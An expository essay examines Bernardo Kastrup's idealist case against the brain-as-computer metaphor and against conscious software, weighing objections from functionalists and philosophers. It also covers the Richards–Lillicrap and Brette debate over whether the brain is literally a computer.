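# Bernardo Kastrup's critique of the brain-as-computer metaphor

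## The brain as computer, and what Kastrup puts in its place

The brain-as-computer metaphor describes the brain as a machine that takes in information through the senses, processes it and sends instructions to the body. A more ambitious version adds that the brain is hardware and the mind is the program running on it. Bernardo Kastrup, a Dutch philosopher and computer engineer, rejects this version. He holds that brain activity is what a living person's experience looks like to an outside observer, and concludes that there is no good reason to expect software that copies the brain's computations to have experience. Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature. Kastrup argues mainly against physicalism, the view that everything, including experience, is physical or fully determined by the physical.

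### Three claims in one sentence

"The brain is a computer" can carry at least three claims, and people who agree on one often part company over another.

The most modest claim is that some of what the brain does is computation. The philosopher Kevin Lande, whom *The brain is a computer, but what is a computer?* (2019) quotes at length, treats this as a framework for research. A scientist fills in the X in "the brain computes X" to get a mathematically precise hypothesis to test. X might be the distance to an object, worked out from the small difference between the images in the two eyes. Scientists can test such a hypothesis without deciding what it feels like to see the object.

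A bolder claim is that the mind is a program, related to the brain as software is to hardware. *Brains Are Not Computers* (2020) reproduces a passage in which the biologist Matthew Cobb describes researchers who see the mind as a kind of operating system on neural hardware, and says they have turned a metaphor into a strict analogy. If they are right, a mind could in principle move to other hardware, as programs do.

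The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes computational functionalism as the idea that computation is sufficient for consciousness. On this view, anything that carries out the right computations has experiences. Someone can accept that the brain computes, and even that remembering a telephone number is a matter of software, while denying that feeling a toothache is. The commentary *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that at most a third of philosophers accept or lean towards computational functionalism. It also cites Susan Schneider and her collaborators' point that many who are functionalists about some kinds of mentality are not functionalists about consciousness.

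People might think the material makes no difference because the same sum can be done in different materials. To add 27 and 15 with a pencil, a person adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 1, 2 and 1 to get 4. On an abacus, the person slides beads, and when the units reach twelve, ten of them go back and one more bead on the tens wire replaces them. A chip holds the two numbers as patterns of high and low voltage, 11011 and 01111 in binary. Its transistors add the columns, carrying as in the pencil method, until the voltages represent 101010, which is binary for 42, the same answer as on paper and on the abacus.

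Each of these counts as addition because of how one state leads to another. Given a rule *f* that maps states to numbers, a process adds if, whenever it starts from states that *f* maps to *a* and *b*, it ends in a state that *f* maps to *a* + *b*. This condition does not depend on whether the process uses graphite, wood or silicon, which is why philosophers call computation medium-independent. Kastrup does not dispute this. In *AI won't be conscious, and here is why* (2023), he observes that a wooden abacus also computes, and that pipes, valves and water could in principle do everything a chip does. Engineers prefer silicon because it is small and cheap.

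But the three additions also differ physically. The chip gets warm and the beads click, and we don't expect either from the pencil just because the answer is the same. Computational functionalists in effect treat experience like the answer, 42, as something that comes with the right computation. A critic can say that experience, like the warmth, depends on what does the computing. The example shows that arithmetic is medium-independent, but not whether experience is. Kastrup's own answer is more basic, because he denies that the brain produces experience at all.

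### One consciousness, many subjects

Kastrup has two doctorates, one in computer engineering from Eindhoven, where he worked on reconfigurable computing and artificial intelligence, and one in philosophy from Radboud University Nijmegen. He directs the Essentia Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit that publishes idealist work on metaphysics, and runs Euclyd, an AI hardware company he co-founded.

Idealist views hold that reality is fundamentally mental. Kastrup calls his version analytic idealism. In his 2019 dissertation, quoted in Closer to Truth's *Kastrup's Analytic Idealism*, he defines it as the view that phenomenal consciousness is fundamental and everything else in nature reduces to "patterns of excitation" of it. The fullest short derivation of this view is in Kastrup's *An Ontological Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (2017).

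Kastrup begins with the fact that when a neurologist scans a patient's brain, the activity on the screen matches what the patient reports feeling. Physicalists take this match as a sign that the brain produces the feeling. Kastrup points out that the neurologist knows about the scan only by seeing it, so the match is between two experiences. These are the patient's own inner life, which he calls the intrinsic view, and the neurologist's perception of it, which he calls the extrinsic appearance. This redescription does not yet refute physicalism, since something people know only through perception may still exist apart from perception, but it leaves room for another explanation of the match.

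Kastrup's next step relies on the hard problem of consciousness. Nobody knows how to deduce the look of red or the feel of disappointment from the mass, charge and momentum of particles, and Kastrup thinks such a deduction is impossible in principle. He therefore treats consciousness as the one thing that need not be derived from anything else. He acknowledges that much of his argument depends on this claim, and concedes that he cannot refute in advance a reader who expects science to solve the hard problem some day. He asks such a reader to hear him out and then compare which theory needs fewer assumptions.

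Kastrup then argues that because brains consist of the same kind of stuff as everything else, it would be arbitrary to say that experience accompanies their activity but not the activity of the rest of the universe. Since the laws of nature hold everywhere, and some philosophers take quantum entanglement to suggest that the cosmos is an irreducible whole, he infers a single universal consciousness. This is probably the quickest step in his derivation. Livers consist of the same stuff as brains but don't do what brains do, and a physicalist will say that experience depends on how the stuff is arranged. Kastrup has already ruled out that reply with his verdict on the hard problem, so his inference depends on that verdict being right.

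Kastrup holds that there is one consciousness, so he must explain why people have separate minds and can't read each other's thoughts. His answer is dissociation, a psychiatric term for a breakdown in the normal integration of memory, perception and identity. In dissociative identity disorder, one person has several centres of awareness, known as alters. Kastrup pictures a mind as a network of mental contents linked by associations, so that a smell evokes a memory and the memory a thought. Ordinarily, any content can lead to any other through some chain of associations. Dissociation removes the links between one cluster of contents and the rest. Contents in the cluster can no longer evoke those outside it, though they remain part of the same mind, much as entries missing from a database's index are still in the database. On this account, each living creature is such a cluster in the universal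 consciousness.

He supports the idea with clinical cases. In 2015 doctors described a German woman whose alters included some who claimed to be blind. When a blind alter was in control, recordings from her scalp lacked the activity that normally accompanies sight, even with her eyes open. The activity returned when a sighted alter took over. In another study, brain scans of patients with the disorder differed clearly from scans of actors pretending to have it. Kastrup takes this second result to show that dissociation has an extrinsic appearance, meaning a way it looks from outside. The two studies are decent evidence that one mind can divide and that the division is visible on a scanner. But both concern people with brains, so they leave open whether a mind without a brain could divide in the same way. Kastrup himself considers the key challenge for idealism to be explaining how separate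 inner lives emerge within one field of consciousness, which Closer to Truth calls the decomposition problem.

Kastrup argues that dissociation in the universal consciousness looks like a living body, just as dissociation in a patient looks like a certain pattern on a scan, and that metabolism is the sign of it. On this view, other people, cats and amoebae are how other dissociated subjects appear to us. In the preface to his book *The Idea of the World*, Kastrup describes the lifeless universe as the outward appearance of a universal thought, possibly an instinctual one, just as a living brain is the outward appearance of a person's inner life.

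### The whirlpool and the dashboard

Kastrup relies largely on two images to explain this to general audiences. One is a whirlpool in a stream, which has a place and a shape but consists only of water, some of which its motion keeps circling in one spot. According to the motto on *Bernardo Kastrup*, a profile page of the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), the brain no more generates mind than a whirlpool generates water. The whirlpool represents localisation because, for Kastrup, a body is the visible form of consciousness circling in one place.

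In *Ripples and whirlpools*, Kastrup (2014) adds ripples to cover lifeless things. Like a whirlpool, a ripple is just water in motion, but it does not gather water around a centre. Stones, thermostats and laptops are ripples. They exist in consciousness, as he thinks everything does, but there is nothing it is like to be one. He uses this contrast to separate his view from panpsychism, the doctrine that all matter is conscious. A commenter on the essay asked where ripples end and whirlpools begin, and whether viruses or organelles count as whirlpools. The question is fair, because there are many kinds of eddy between a ripple and a whirlpool.

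Kastrup uses the dashboard as a metaphor for perception. A pilot flying through cloud can land safely without seeing the ground by reading altitude and speed off the instruments. The instruments give accurate information about the sky but look nothing like it. In the podcast episode *Why Materialism is Baloney*, Kastrup says that no pilot confuses the dashboard with the world, but people do when they take the physical world for reality itself. In his view, colours, shapes and solid objects are readings on dials, and physics studies how the dials behave. Neuroscience does too, because a brain on an operating table is also something people perceive.

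Kastrup's *The Universe as Cosmic Dashboard*, published in Scientific American, cites two lines of research to support his comparison of perception to a dashboard. Donald Hoffman's group at the University of California, Irvine, argues that evolution favours perceptions that help an animal survive over perceptions that show the world as it is, much as a desktop icon helps a user without resembling the file. Karl Friston and his collaborators argue that an organism whose inner states mirrored its surroundings could not hold its structure together, so it has to encode them. If both are right, perception is a coded display. Neither result shows that what lies behind the display is mental, and a physicalist can accept the dashboard and still believe that the world behind it is physical. Kastrup partly concedes this in the 2017 paper, noting that Friston's mathematics is compatible with any ontology.

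### What becomes of the metaphor

If all this is right, describing the brain as a machine that turns signals into experience reverses cause and effect. In Kastrup's account, a person's inner life causes the appearance that others perceive as brain activity. The two are correlated because an appearance generally correlates with the thing that appears.

An obvious objection is that changing the brain changes experience. Alcohol, anaesthetics and blows to the head all do this, whereas bending an altimeter's needle does not change the aircraft's height. Kastrup replies that the drug, too, is an extrinsic appearance of mental activity outside the person. He says this activity disturbs the person's experience across the dissociative boundary, much as a thought can disturb an emotion. The reply is consistent, but it predicts the same drug effects as physicalism, so experiments of this kind cannot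 decide between the two views.

Kastrup thinks psychedelic drugs provide evidence against the view that the brain generates experience. He cites imaging studies in which unusually rich experiences accompany reduced activity in several brain areas. He argues that this would be odd if brain activity generated the experience, but not if brain activity is an image of it, since an image may leave out much of what it depicts. The neuropsychopharmacologist David Nutt disagrees, as Closer to Truth reports. He suggests that disorder in the cortex may reduce its normal inhibition of the emotional centres below, which would explain the richness without untestable metaphysics. Kastrup counters that reduced inhibition should increase activity somewhere, and that the scans show no such increase. Even if he is right about the scans, they lend little support to his own theory, which would also have been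 compatible with the opposite finding because it allows the image to be either faithful or incomplete.

On Kastrup's account, an engineer who reproduces the brain's patterns of information flow reproduces features of an appearance, and this need not produce a mind, just as building a second altimeter with the same reading does not lift an aircraft. He writes that it "does not logically follow" that mimicking a nervous system's outward appearance will also reproduce its inner view. A few lines later he goes further, saying that there will be nothing it is like to be the resulting machines, even if they behave exactly like living organisms. The argument from appearances supports only the weaker statement. It leaves open the possibility that a sufficiently faithful copy might be the appearance of a new subject, and Kastrup needs his further claim about metabolism to make that implausible. In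 the 2023 essay he keeps to the weaker wording, saying that he cannot categorically refute conscious AI but sees no reason to believe in it.

Kastrup accepts more of the computer description than his rhetoric might suggest. The same essay describes a living brain as processing data through the release of neurotransmitters, so he accepts that the brain computes, at least in a loose sense. In Scientific American's *Sentient Robots, Conscious Spoons and Other Cheerful Follies*, he allows that a computer may effectively emulate the information processing in a human brain, and he calls intelligence an objectively measurable property that engineers can unquestionably build. In Mind Matters News' *Can Computers Think?*, he answers that it depends on what "think" means. He says computers do think if thinking is data processing that gets something done, and that artificial intelligence in this sense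 is already a reality. But he is highly confident that they don't think if thinking includes there being something it feels like to have the thought.

In *The cognitive short-circuit of 'artificial consciousness'*, Kastrup (2015) says that observers can establish whether a machine is intelligent by watching what it does. They cannot test whether it has experience, because they have access only to its architecture and behaviour. For the same reason, a sceptic cannot demonstrate that experience is absent.

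Kastrup's favourite test case is the work of Pentti Haikonen, a Finnish engineer who set out to build conscious machines while at Nokia. Haikonen wanted to avoid arbitrary binary codes. If a camera looked at a fruit, one wire would carry a signal for red, another for large and another for textured. The machine would keep these signals separate throughout processing, so that each stayed tied to the quality it stood for. Artificial neurons would then link the signals by association, as Haikonen thought the brain does. Kastrup considers this perhaps the cleverest architecture proposed for the purpose, and he is willing to believe that it would produce an intelligent machine, but he finds no felt understanding of the signals in it. He told Mind Matters News that voltages go up in one place and down in another, and that keeping track of what they refer to does not change that.

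## Why Kastrup denies that software could reproduce a mind

Kastrup objects that voltages rise and fall in Haikonen's machine without any felt understanding, and he extends this objection to all software, however closely it imitates the brain. He supports it with four main arguments. A physicalist could use his arguments about a simulated kidney and about abstraction, since neither depends on a universal consciousness. Without idealism, his argument about water pipes counts as much against brains as against computers. His argument about metabolism makes sense only to someone who already accepts that a living body is the extrinsic appearance of a separate subject.

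### The simulated kidney

In *The lunacy of 'machine consciousness'* (2023), Kastrup says that he could run a simulation of kidney function on his iMac, accurate down to the molecular level, and no sane person would expect the iMac to urinate on his desk. He finds it peculiar that people who understand this still expect a simulation of the brain's information flow to become conscious. He had used the example since at least 2015. John Searle, a philosopher who, unlike Kastrup, thought that brains cause consciousness, made a similar point in 1980 when he argued that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet.

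The argument does show that accuracy alone is no reason to think a brain simulation has experience, because adding detail to a description of a kidney never turns it into a kidney.

But some simulations do have the property they simulate. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, give the example of a program that mimics the logic gates of a desktop calculator. When someone types in 2 + 2 and the program returns 4, it has actually added the numbers, so it is a calculator. Digital money is also real money. Whether a simulation has the property depends on what it leaves out. A simulation of a hurricane keeps the mathematical relations between the water and the moving air but leaves out the water and air themselves, which are what a hurricane is made of. The simulated calculator leaves out nothing that matters, because adding consists in the relations.

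Kastrup's kidney analogy works only if experience is like urine, which a simulated kidney doesn't produce, and unlike arithmetic, which a simulated calculator does perform. Computational functionalists deny this, and Chandaria and colleagues rightly conclude that the simulation argument assumes its answer. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that anyone who denies experience to a simulation must name the relevant structure it lacks. They don't claim that every simulation is conscious, and they allow that a digital one may not be if experience depends on something like metabolic cycles. Kastrup's candidate is metabolism, but his argument then depends on his case for metabolism rather than on the kidney analogy.

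In a comment under the 2023 article, a reader called TiborZ Koos asked what Kastrup thinks of dialysis machines, which do a kidney's work without proteins or cells. Kastrup could fairly answer that a dialysis machine physically removes waste from blood rather than simulating the process, so the example doesn't undermine his point about software. It does show that cleaning blood doesn't require living tissue. The kidney analogy therefore supports his case against software, but not the stronger view that only living things have inner lives. Anyone who likes the analogy should be open to the idea that a non-living machine with the right physical workings could have experience.

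### What a brain and a chip have in common

Kastrup asks his readers to imagine a brain and a computer on a table. The brain is moist and carbon-based, burns ATP (the molecule that carries energy in cells) and processes data by releasing neurotransmitters, while the computer is dry and silicon-based and processes data by opening and closing switches. They are alike only in their patterns of information flow, and Kastrup thinks it arbitrary to count that one similarity while dismissing so many differences.

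A computer scientist commented under the essay that nobody in the field seriously imagined a physical resemblance. When people classify things by function, they ignore differences that don't affect that function. An artificial heart of plastic or titanium is a heart if it pumps blood, and birds and aeroplanes both have wings because feathered and metal ones both produce lift. Physicists likewise ignore where each molecule is when they measure a gas's temperature, because those details make no difference to it. For a mind, the relevant differences are those that affect experience. Kastrup's list doesn't help identify them, because it notes that brains are moist and chips are dry without showing that moisture has anything to do with feeling.

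Chandaria and colleagues describe the disagreement as one about levels of description. The right level for experience is the coarsest one that still includes everything experience depends on. For a computational functionalist, that level is the algorithm, so two machines running the same algorithm do not differ in experience. Someone who thinks brain chemistry matters needs a finer description, though it too leaves out some details.

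Kastrup cannot object to abstraction as such, because his own view also relies on it. He counts both people and amoebae as subjects, although an amoeba has no brain or nerves. To find what the two share, he must set aside almost everything a neurologist knows about people and keep metabolism, which is itself a broad term for a great many chemical processes. He may have good reasons for choosing that level of description.

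In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) gives abstraction a larger role in his argument than Kastrup does, and he doesn't rely on idealism. He argues that symbolic computation isn't a physical process in its own right. Physical quantities vary continuously, and someone has to divide them into a finite set of meaningful states before there are any symbols to compute with. Lerchner thinks only an agent that already has experience can do this, so computation cannot be the source of experience. Kastrup comes close to this view when he says that digital and analogue computers both move charges around and differ only in how people interpret them.

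Kanai and Ma offer a way to resist this. They count a state as the system's own if it makes a causal difference to how the system behaves when something disturbs it. In a chip, a high voltage switches the next transistor and a low one doesn't, whether or not anybody is reading the output. This is a good answer to the charge that computation exists only in an observer's interpretation, but *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) counters that tying a computation to a mechanism still gives it no intrinsic significance. In any case, Lerchner's argument would not fully establish Kastrup's conclusion. Lerchner says explicitly that it doesn't reserve consciousness for biology, and that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution.

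### Valves and water

Kastrup also imagines a computer made of plumbing, with pipes instead of wires, water instead of electricity, and valves instead of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. A transistor passes or blocks a current depending on another electrical signal, so each valve has to open or close depending on the pressure in another pipe.

Plumbing can calculate. If two valves sit one after the other in a pipe, water reaches the far end only when both are open. If an open valve stands for 1, a closed one for 0, and water at the far end for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers call this an AND gate. It can do a small part of the sum 27 + 15. In binary both numbers end in 1, so both valves open, and the water that gets through is the 1 to carry. Two valves side by side, on branches that rejoin, make an OR gate, because water gets through if either is open.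 With one more kind of valve, which shuts when pressure arrives and so turns 1 into 0, a plumber could build any logic circuit that a chip designer can. A copy of a present-day chip would need tens of billions of valves.

Kastrup estimates that the plumbing of a typical home does the work of about 5 to 10 transistors. If a large enough water computer would have experience, he says, people should wonder whether their own pipes have it too, and whether turning off the mains before a holiday is murder. If they think the pipes have none, he asks how adding more of the same pipes and valves could produce it. He makes the same argument about electronics. AI software runs on the kind of parallel processors that graphics cards have contained for years, so if future AI will have experience, he thinks today's phones must have it already.

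A functionalist will reply that arrangement matters, since ten billion transistors can play chess even though ten can't, and nothing mysterious explains the difference. Kastrup answers in his 2015 essay with the example of a snowflake. Physicists can deduce its shape from the properties of water molecules, just as engineers could in principle trace a chess move back to a computer's switches. On his view of the hard problem, nobody can deduce a feeling from particles in this way. He says that linking parts that have no experience is like associating zeros with zeros, so it can't produce experience.

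This answer defends the water-pipe argument against the functionalist, but it also extends the argument to brains. Adding neurons looks no more likely to produce experience than adding valves does, yet physicalists believe that enough neurons, suitably connected, do produce it. If they are right, people's failure to see how a thing could produce experience is no sign that it doesn't, and a water computer might produce experience as a brain does. Kastrup accepts the parallel. In Scientific American he says that the gap between physical quantities and felt qualities should make people question whether any arrangement of matter, including a brain, generates consciousness.

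Kastrup's idealism doesn't need extra neurons to create experience, because on his view consciousness is there from the start and a living brain is what a dissociated part of it looks like. But he still has to explain how one consciousness divides, which raises a similar threshold problem. At some time in the Earth's past, chemistry became metabolism, presumably by small steps, and it is hard to see how a few more reactions of a familiar kind could have closed off a private inner life. The water-pipe argument therefore gives a physicalist no reason to treat plumbing differently from brains. To justify the distinction, Kastrup needs grounds for saying that a brain is what a dissociated subject looks like and a water computer isn't.

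### Metabolism as the sign of a subject

Kastrup reasons from the living things we know. Each person knows one subject from the inside, and from the outside that subject looks like a human body. Other animals resemble us enough for us to credit them with inner lives. Kastrup extends this reasoning to the simplest organisms and infers that metabolism, which all organisms share, is the most basic appearance of dissociation. Since he knows of no other, he thinks the only reasonable way to make a new subject is to make something that metabolises. He therefore equates the search for artificial consciousness with the search for abiogenesis, the creation of life from non-life. He adds in Scientific American that if this search succeeds, the result will be biology again, not a computer emulation of it.

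The fact that all known conscious subjects metabolise is some reason to think conscious software unlikely, but a much weaker reason to rule it out. People identified those subjects by their resemblance to themselves, so they would have missed any subject that looked nothing like an animal, and Kastrup himself says that no test could reveal one. The known subjects also share features other than metabolism, such as being made of cells and carrying genetic material, and observation can't show which shared feature is the sign of a subject.

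His clinical evidence doesn't point to metabolism either. Patients with dissociative identity disorder are his model for how one mind becomes several, and their alters share one body and one metabolism. Scans show their dissociation as a pattern of brain activity. Kastrup can reply that this is dissociation within a person, whereas a body is what dissociation from the universe looks like. But if dissociation can look different in these two cases, he has less reason to be sure what it would look like in a third.

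A reader commenting on the 2023 essay noted that, on Kastrup's view, the lifeless universe as a whole has an inner life, though it burns no ATP and has no neurotransmitters. The reader asked why it is absurd, then, to suggest that a lifeless part of the universe has one too. Kastrup answered that metabolism is the appearance only of dissociated inner life, and that the universe as a whole is not dissociated. The reader objected that a boundary has two sides, so the universal mind is as cut off from us as we are from it. Kastrup agreed that the boundary creates two mental spaces but saw no reason why both should look alike. His reply is coherent, but in it he concedes that something lifeless can have experience, so the differences he stresses in the essay between a moist brain and a dry chip cannot settle whether a chip could have it.

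Idealism alone doesn't settle the question either. The same reader mentioned Thomas Campbell, another idealist, who thinks consciousness could use a computer as its avatar if the computer offered interesting enough choices. Chandaria and colleagues point out that even if reality is fundamentally mental, someone still has to find out which kinds of organisation go with a rich inner life, and an idealist can investigate this in the same way as a physicalist. A person can also link experience to life without being an idealist, as Seth (2026) does in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*.

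*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) builds on Kastrup's idealism and tries to explain why metabolism has to be the sign of a separate subject. A separate subject needs a boundary. Physical boundaries decay unless something renews them, and Bekkers and Ciaunica think that only a living thing does this for itself. An AI, they say, is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, and people draw a line around it wherever they like. They answer the objection that data centres also take in energy to keep going by arguing that a data centre doesn't build itself and that its hardware has no stake in whether the algorithm survives.

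This version improves on Kastrup's because it gives a reason and not just a list of cases. But it shows at most that organisms make their own physical boundaries, and getting from there to a private inner life takes a further step. Kastrup's own account of boundaries doesn't obviously supply it. In Scientific American he contrasts objects like rivers, whose edges are a matter of convention, with subjects, whose limits depend on such things as how far their internal perceptions reach. That criterion is about what a subject perceives and doesn't involve chemistry.

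### The exchange with Susan Schneider

Kastrup admits that none of this proves that conscious AI is impossible. He started writing the 2023 essay ten minutes after an IAI debate with Donald Hoffman and the philosopher Susan Schneider, because time had run out before he could answer her.

Believers in conscious AI like to ask why computers can't have inner lives if brains can. In the debate, Kastrup replied by asking why people can't fly by flapping their upper limbs if birds can. Schneider countered that if the Wright brothers had believed that only birds can fly, they would never have bothered to build an aeroplane, and aeroplanes fly without being birds.

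Kastrup answers in writing that something can be possible without being plausible. A nineteenth-century teapot could be orbiting Saturn if aliens stole it and dropped it there, but nobody has any reason to think so. He says the same of conscious AI and of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity who moves the planets with invisible noodles. He adds that if the comparison with flight supported conscious AI, it would also support conscious phones, since phones and the computers that run AI are made of the same materials and work by moving charges.

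Kastrup is right that the aeroplane example establishes only a possibility. His point about phones is weaker, because things made of the same material can do different things. An aluminium wing can fly even though an aluminium ladder can't. Kastrup can correctly reply that engineers understand lift while nobody understands experience, but he is then relying on the hard problem again, not on the sameness of the materials.

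The Monster is a poor comparison too, because people have reasons for taking conscious machines seriously, even if the reasons turn out to be bad. Eric Schwitzgebel describes one in *AI and Consciousness*. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised parts. In 2017 the theory's leading advocate, Stanislas Dehaene, and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Kastrup thinks such theories fail, but he can't dismiss them without argument, as he could the Monster.

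Schneider (2017) had long called AI consciousness an important open question, and she defends a "wait and see" approach in her reply to Kastrup, *'Machine consciousness' is not lunacy*. She says that conscious AI doesn't strike her as logically or conceptually impossible, since people can understand Asimov's robot stories, but adds that this doesn't mean conscious machines will exist. So she accepts the distinction between possible and plausible, and she and Kastrup differ mainly over what to do in the meantime. Kastrup thinks such open-mindedness wastes public money on the rights of machines that have no use for them. He also complains that nobody can refute an agnostic, who takes no definite position.

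Waiting makes sense only if there is something to look for, and Kastrup and Schneider disagree about whether there is. Kastrup thinks that no test can detect experience. Schneider wants "a battery of tests" and a verdict case by case, according to FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?*, a September 2026 report on an interview with her. She says that a large language model may well feel nothing, so she and Kastrup are closer on today's chatbots than the word "lunacy" suggests. She takes more seriously a system from the company Cortical Labs that connects living neurons in a dish to computing hardware. Because those neurons metabolise, Kastrup's own criterion gives him a reason to take them seriously too.

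### Creativity and calculation

In 2015 a reader of Kastrup's blog predicted that AI far smarter than people would arrive this century. Kastrup replied in the comments that he wouldn't worry much. He suspected that much of human creative power comes from "the stream, not the whirlpool", meaning from beyond the individual mind, and that it emerges through intuition, "not mere calculation". He added that he had worked on the problem for years.

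It was a passing remark, and he hedged it. But unlike his claims about experience, people can check its consequences. If creative work draws on a source that computers cannot reach, computers should do badly wherever following known methods isn't enough. Research mathematics is a fair test, because someone has to find an idea before anyone can verify it. AI has lately done well there. At the start of December, Fleming (2026) wrote in *Unconscious by default?* of its "staggering advances in mathematics in the past few weeks".

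These advances are strong evidence against the remark, at least in mathematics. Kastrup could reply that the models learned from human writing and so rely on human intuition indirectly. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's work, and when a model finds a step that nobody had written down, it does so by calculation.

A computer's proofs don't refute his claim about experience. In the essay above that comment thread, he had already accepted that a machine could be intelligent while all its processing went on "in the dark". A valid proof is evidence of ability, whether or not finding it involved any experience. To make it evidence of experience, someone would have to show that the ability requires experience, and theorems alone can't show that. Chandaria and colleagues also treat intelligence and consciousness as separate in principle. They add that the features that matter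 in theories of consciousness overlap with those needed for general intelligence, so on some theories a more capable AI is a better candidate for experience. On Kastrup's theory it is not, because a computer that proves theorems still has no metabolism.

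## Whether neuroscientists think the brain is a computer

Neuroscientists who debate whether the brain is a computer mostly argue with one another about the general metaphor and rarely discuss Kastrup. The neurologist Steven Novella did answer him by name, but he was defending a different claim.

In *What Is Consciousness?*, Novella (2012) argues that the brain causes the mind. He describes stroke patients who no longer know that the left half of the world exists, and studies in which brain activity precedes a person's awareness of a mental state. He admits that he can't explain how the brain generates experience, but treats that as a separate question from whether it does. His argument doesn't require the brain to be a computer. Novella did call it "a complex biological computer" in a 2020 blog post quoted by Mind Matters (2020), but there he was arguing against dualism, the view that the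 mind is separate from the brain. His evidence doesn't rule out Kastrup's idealism either. An idealist can say that the early activity is how a mental process looks before the person becomes aware of it.

### A definition that makes the brain a computer

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on brains and artificial neural networks, argued that the dispute over the metaphor is about the word "computer", which computer scientists use differently from most other people. They think the brain is literally a computer in the computer scientists' sense but clearly not in the everyday sense.

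The computer scientists' sense begins with the algorithm, a finite set of instructions, such as those for long division, that someone can follow mechanically to reach an answer. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each made this idea precise to prove that no algorithm could solve certain problems. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Church's definition looked different but proved equivalent, and computer scientists now largely accept that a Turing machine could run any algorithm. A function is computable if some algorithm works out its values.

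Richards and Lillicrap point out that computer scientists reserve the word "computer" for physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function. A thrown ball follows a computable function, since an algorithm can calculate its path, but it isn't a computer in this sense because it can only trace that path. "In theory" here means ignoring limits of time, memory, energy and noise, which affect laptops too.

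Richards and Lillicrap assume that the brain is physical machinery, and give two reasons for thinking it meets the rest of the definition. One is that a person with pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any computer program by hand. When Church and Turing were writing, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living.

Their other reason comes from neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a formal neuron that is either on or off. It multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, the strength of that connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, it is an AND gate, like two valves in a row in Kastrup's plumbing. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes it an OR gate. With a single input of weight −1 and a threshold of 0, it reverses its input. Networks built from these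 three parts can compute any logical function, as they can with valves.

A circuit of this kind handles inputs of a fixed size, whereas an algorithm such as long division works on numbers of any length and may need any amount of working memory. In 1995, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a finite network whose neurons feed back into one another can simulate a Turing machine, provided that the neurons can take values between on and off. Such a value can hold an unlimited string of digits and so serve as the machine's tape. Real neurons are far too noisy to store unlimited digits, but real computers have limited memory too. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that if real neural circuits can do at least what artificial ones can, brains can in theory compute any computable function.

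Richards and Lillicrap agree with critics that a bouncing ball isn't a computer just because scientists can simulate it, and their argument doesn't rely on simulation.

Richards and Lillicrap also agree with the critics that the brain is not a computer in the everyday sense. Most people, including many academics, think of a computer as a human-made device that passively turns inputs into outputs by following stored instructions in sequence. Brains do many things at once, spread their memories over many connections, and constantly move the body, which changes what the senses receive next. Richards and Lillicrap therefore ask scientists to say which definition they are using. They want to keep the computer science definition because it lets researchers ask what kind of computer the brain is. Ideas from data compression, for example, have helped explain how the brain represents images.

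### Who programs the brain?

Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris, thinks Richards and Lillicrap are mistaken to rely on the words "in theory". In *Brains as Computers* (2022), he replies that a computer is a programmable machine, one that does whatever a set of explicit instructions specifies. He asks readers to imagine an enormous pile of electronic components. For any computable function, somebody could assemble some of the components into a circuit that computes it, but the pile is still not a computer. To make it one, an engineer would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit when a user asks for it.

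This is a good objection to the argument from neural networks. The formal neuron changes from an AND gate into an OR gate only when someone lowers its threshold. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof does cover a single fixed network that can run any program it receives as input, but nobody has shown that a brain is wired that way.

The argument from pencil and paper is stronger. In 2022 Brette accepted that an educated person who carries out instructions might literally, if trivially, be a computer, but he said that a brain, a cat or a young child is not. In his 2026 book he denies that even a person can be one. His earlier position seems right, since someone who can follow any written list of instructions is programmable in the ordinary sense. But people have to learn this skill, and we can infer little from it about what their brains do when they recognise a face.

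If the brain is programmable, something must program it. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who mapped the brain areas for touch and movement, was a dualist who thought the mind was the brain's programmer rather than its program. Most neuroscientists reject this kind of dualism, so they need another explanation of what programs the brain.

In "The Brain, In Theory," an excerpt from the fourth chapter of his book, Brette rejects the claims that evolution programs the brain and that the brain programs itself by learning. He argues that programming means laying out instructions to reach a goal, whereas natural selection works on random changes and has no goal. The genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops, but it doesn't list the connections between neurons. As for learning, Brette argues that it changes the brain only in ways that the brain's own processes allow, which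 is why a cat can't program itself to play chess.

Many people would say that the brain's program is its synaptic weights, the strengths of the connections between its neurons, but Brette thinks this idea comes from the way scientists build models. A modeller chooses the weights and holds them fixed while the neurons' activity changes according to the model's laws. The weights are then parameters, and the activity consists of dynamical variables. In a living brain nobody sets the weights, and they keep changing as the brain works, so they are dynamical variables too. An organism also continually produces its own structure, including its synapses, so there is no fixed hardware for which the weights could be the software.

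The weights could still be a program even though they change, because a program on an ordinary computer can rewrite its own instructions while it runs. Brette's stronger argument is that a program has to specify what the machine will do, and the weights alone don't, since so much else in the brain changes with them. Anyone who says the mind is a program still has to show which part of the brain's activity is the program and which part runs it.

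However, a thing can compute without being programmable. A basic pocket calculator can add, but its owner can't reprogram it. So Brette also asks what it means to say that the brain computes.

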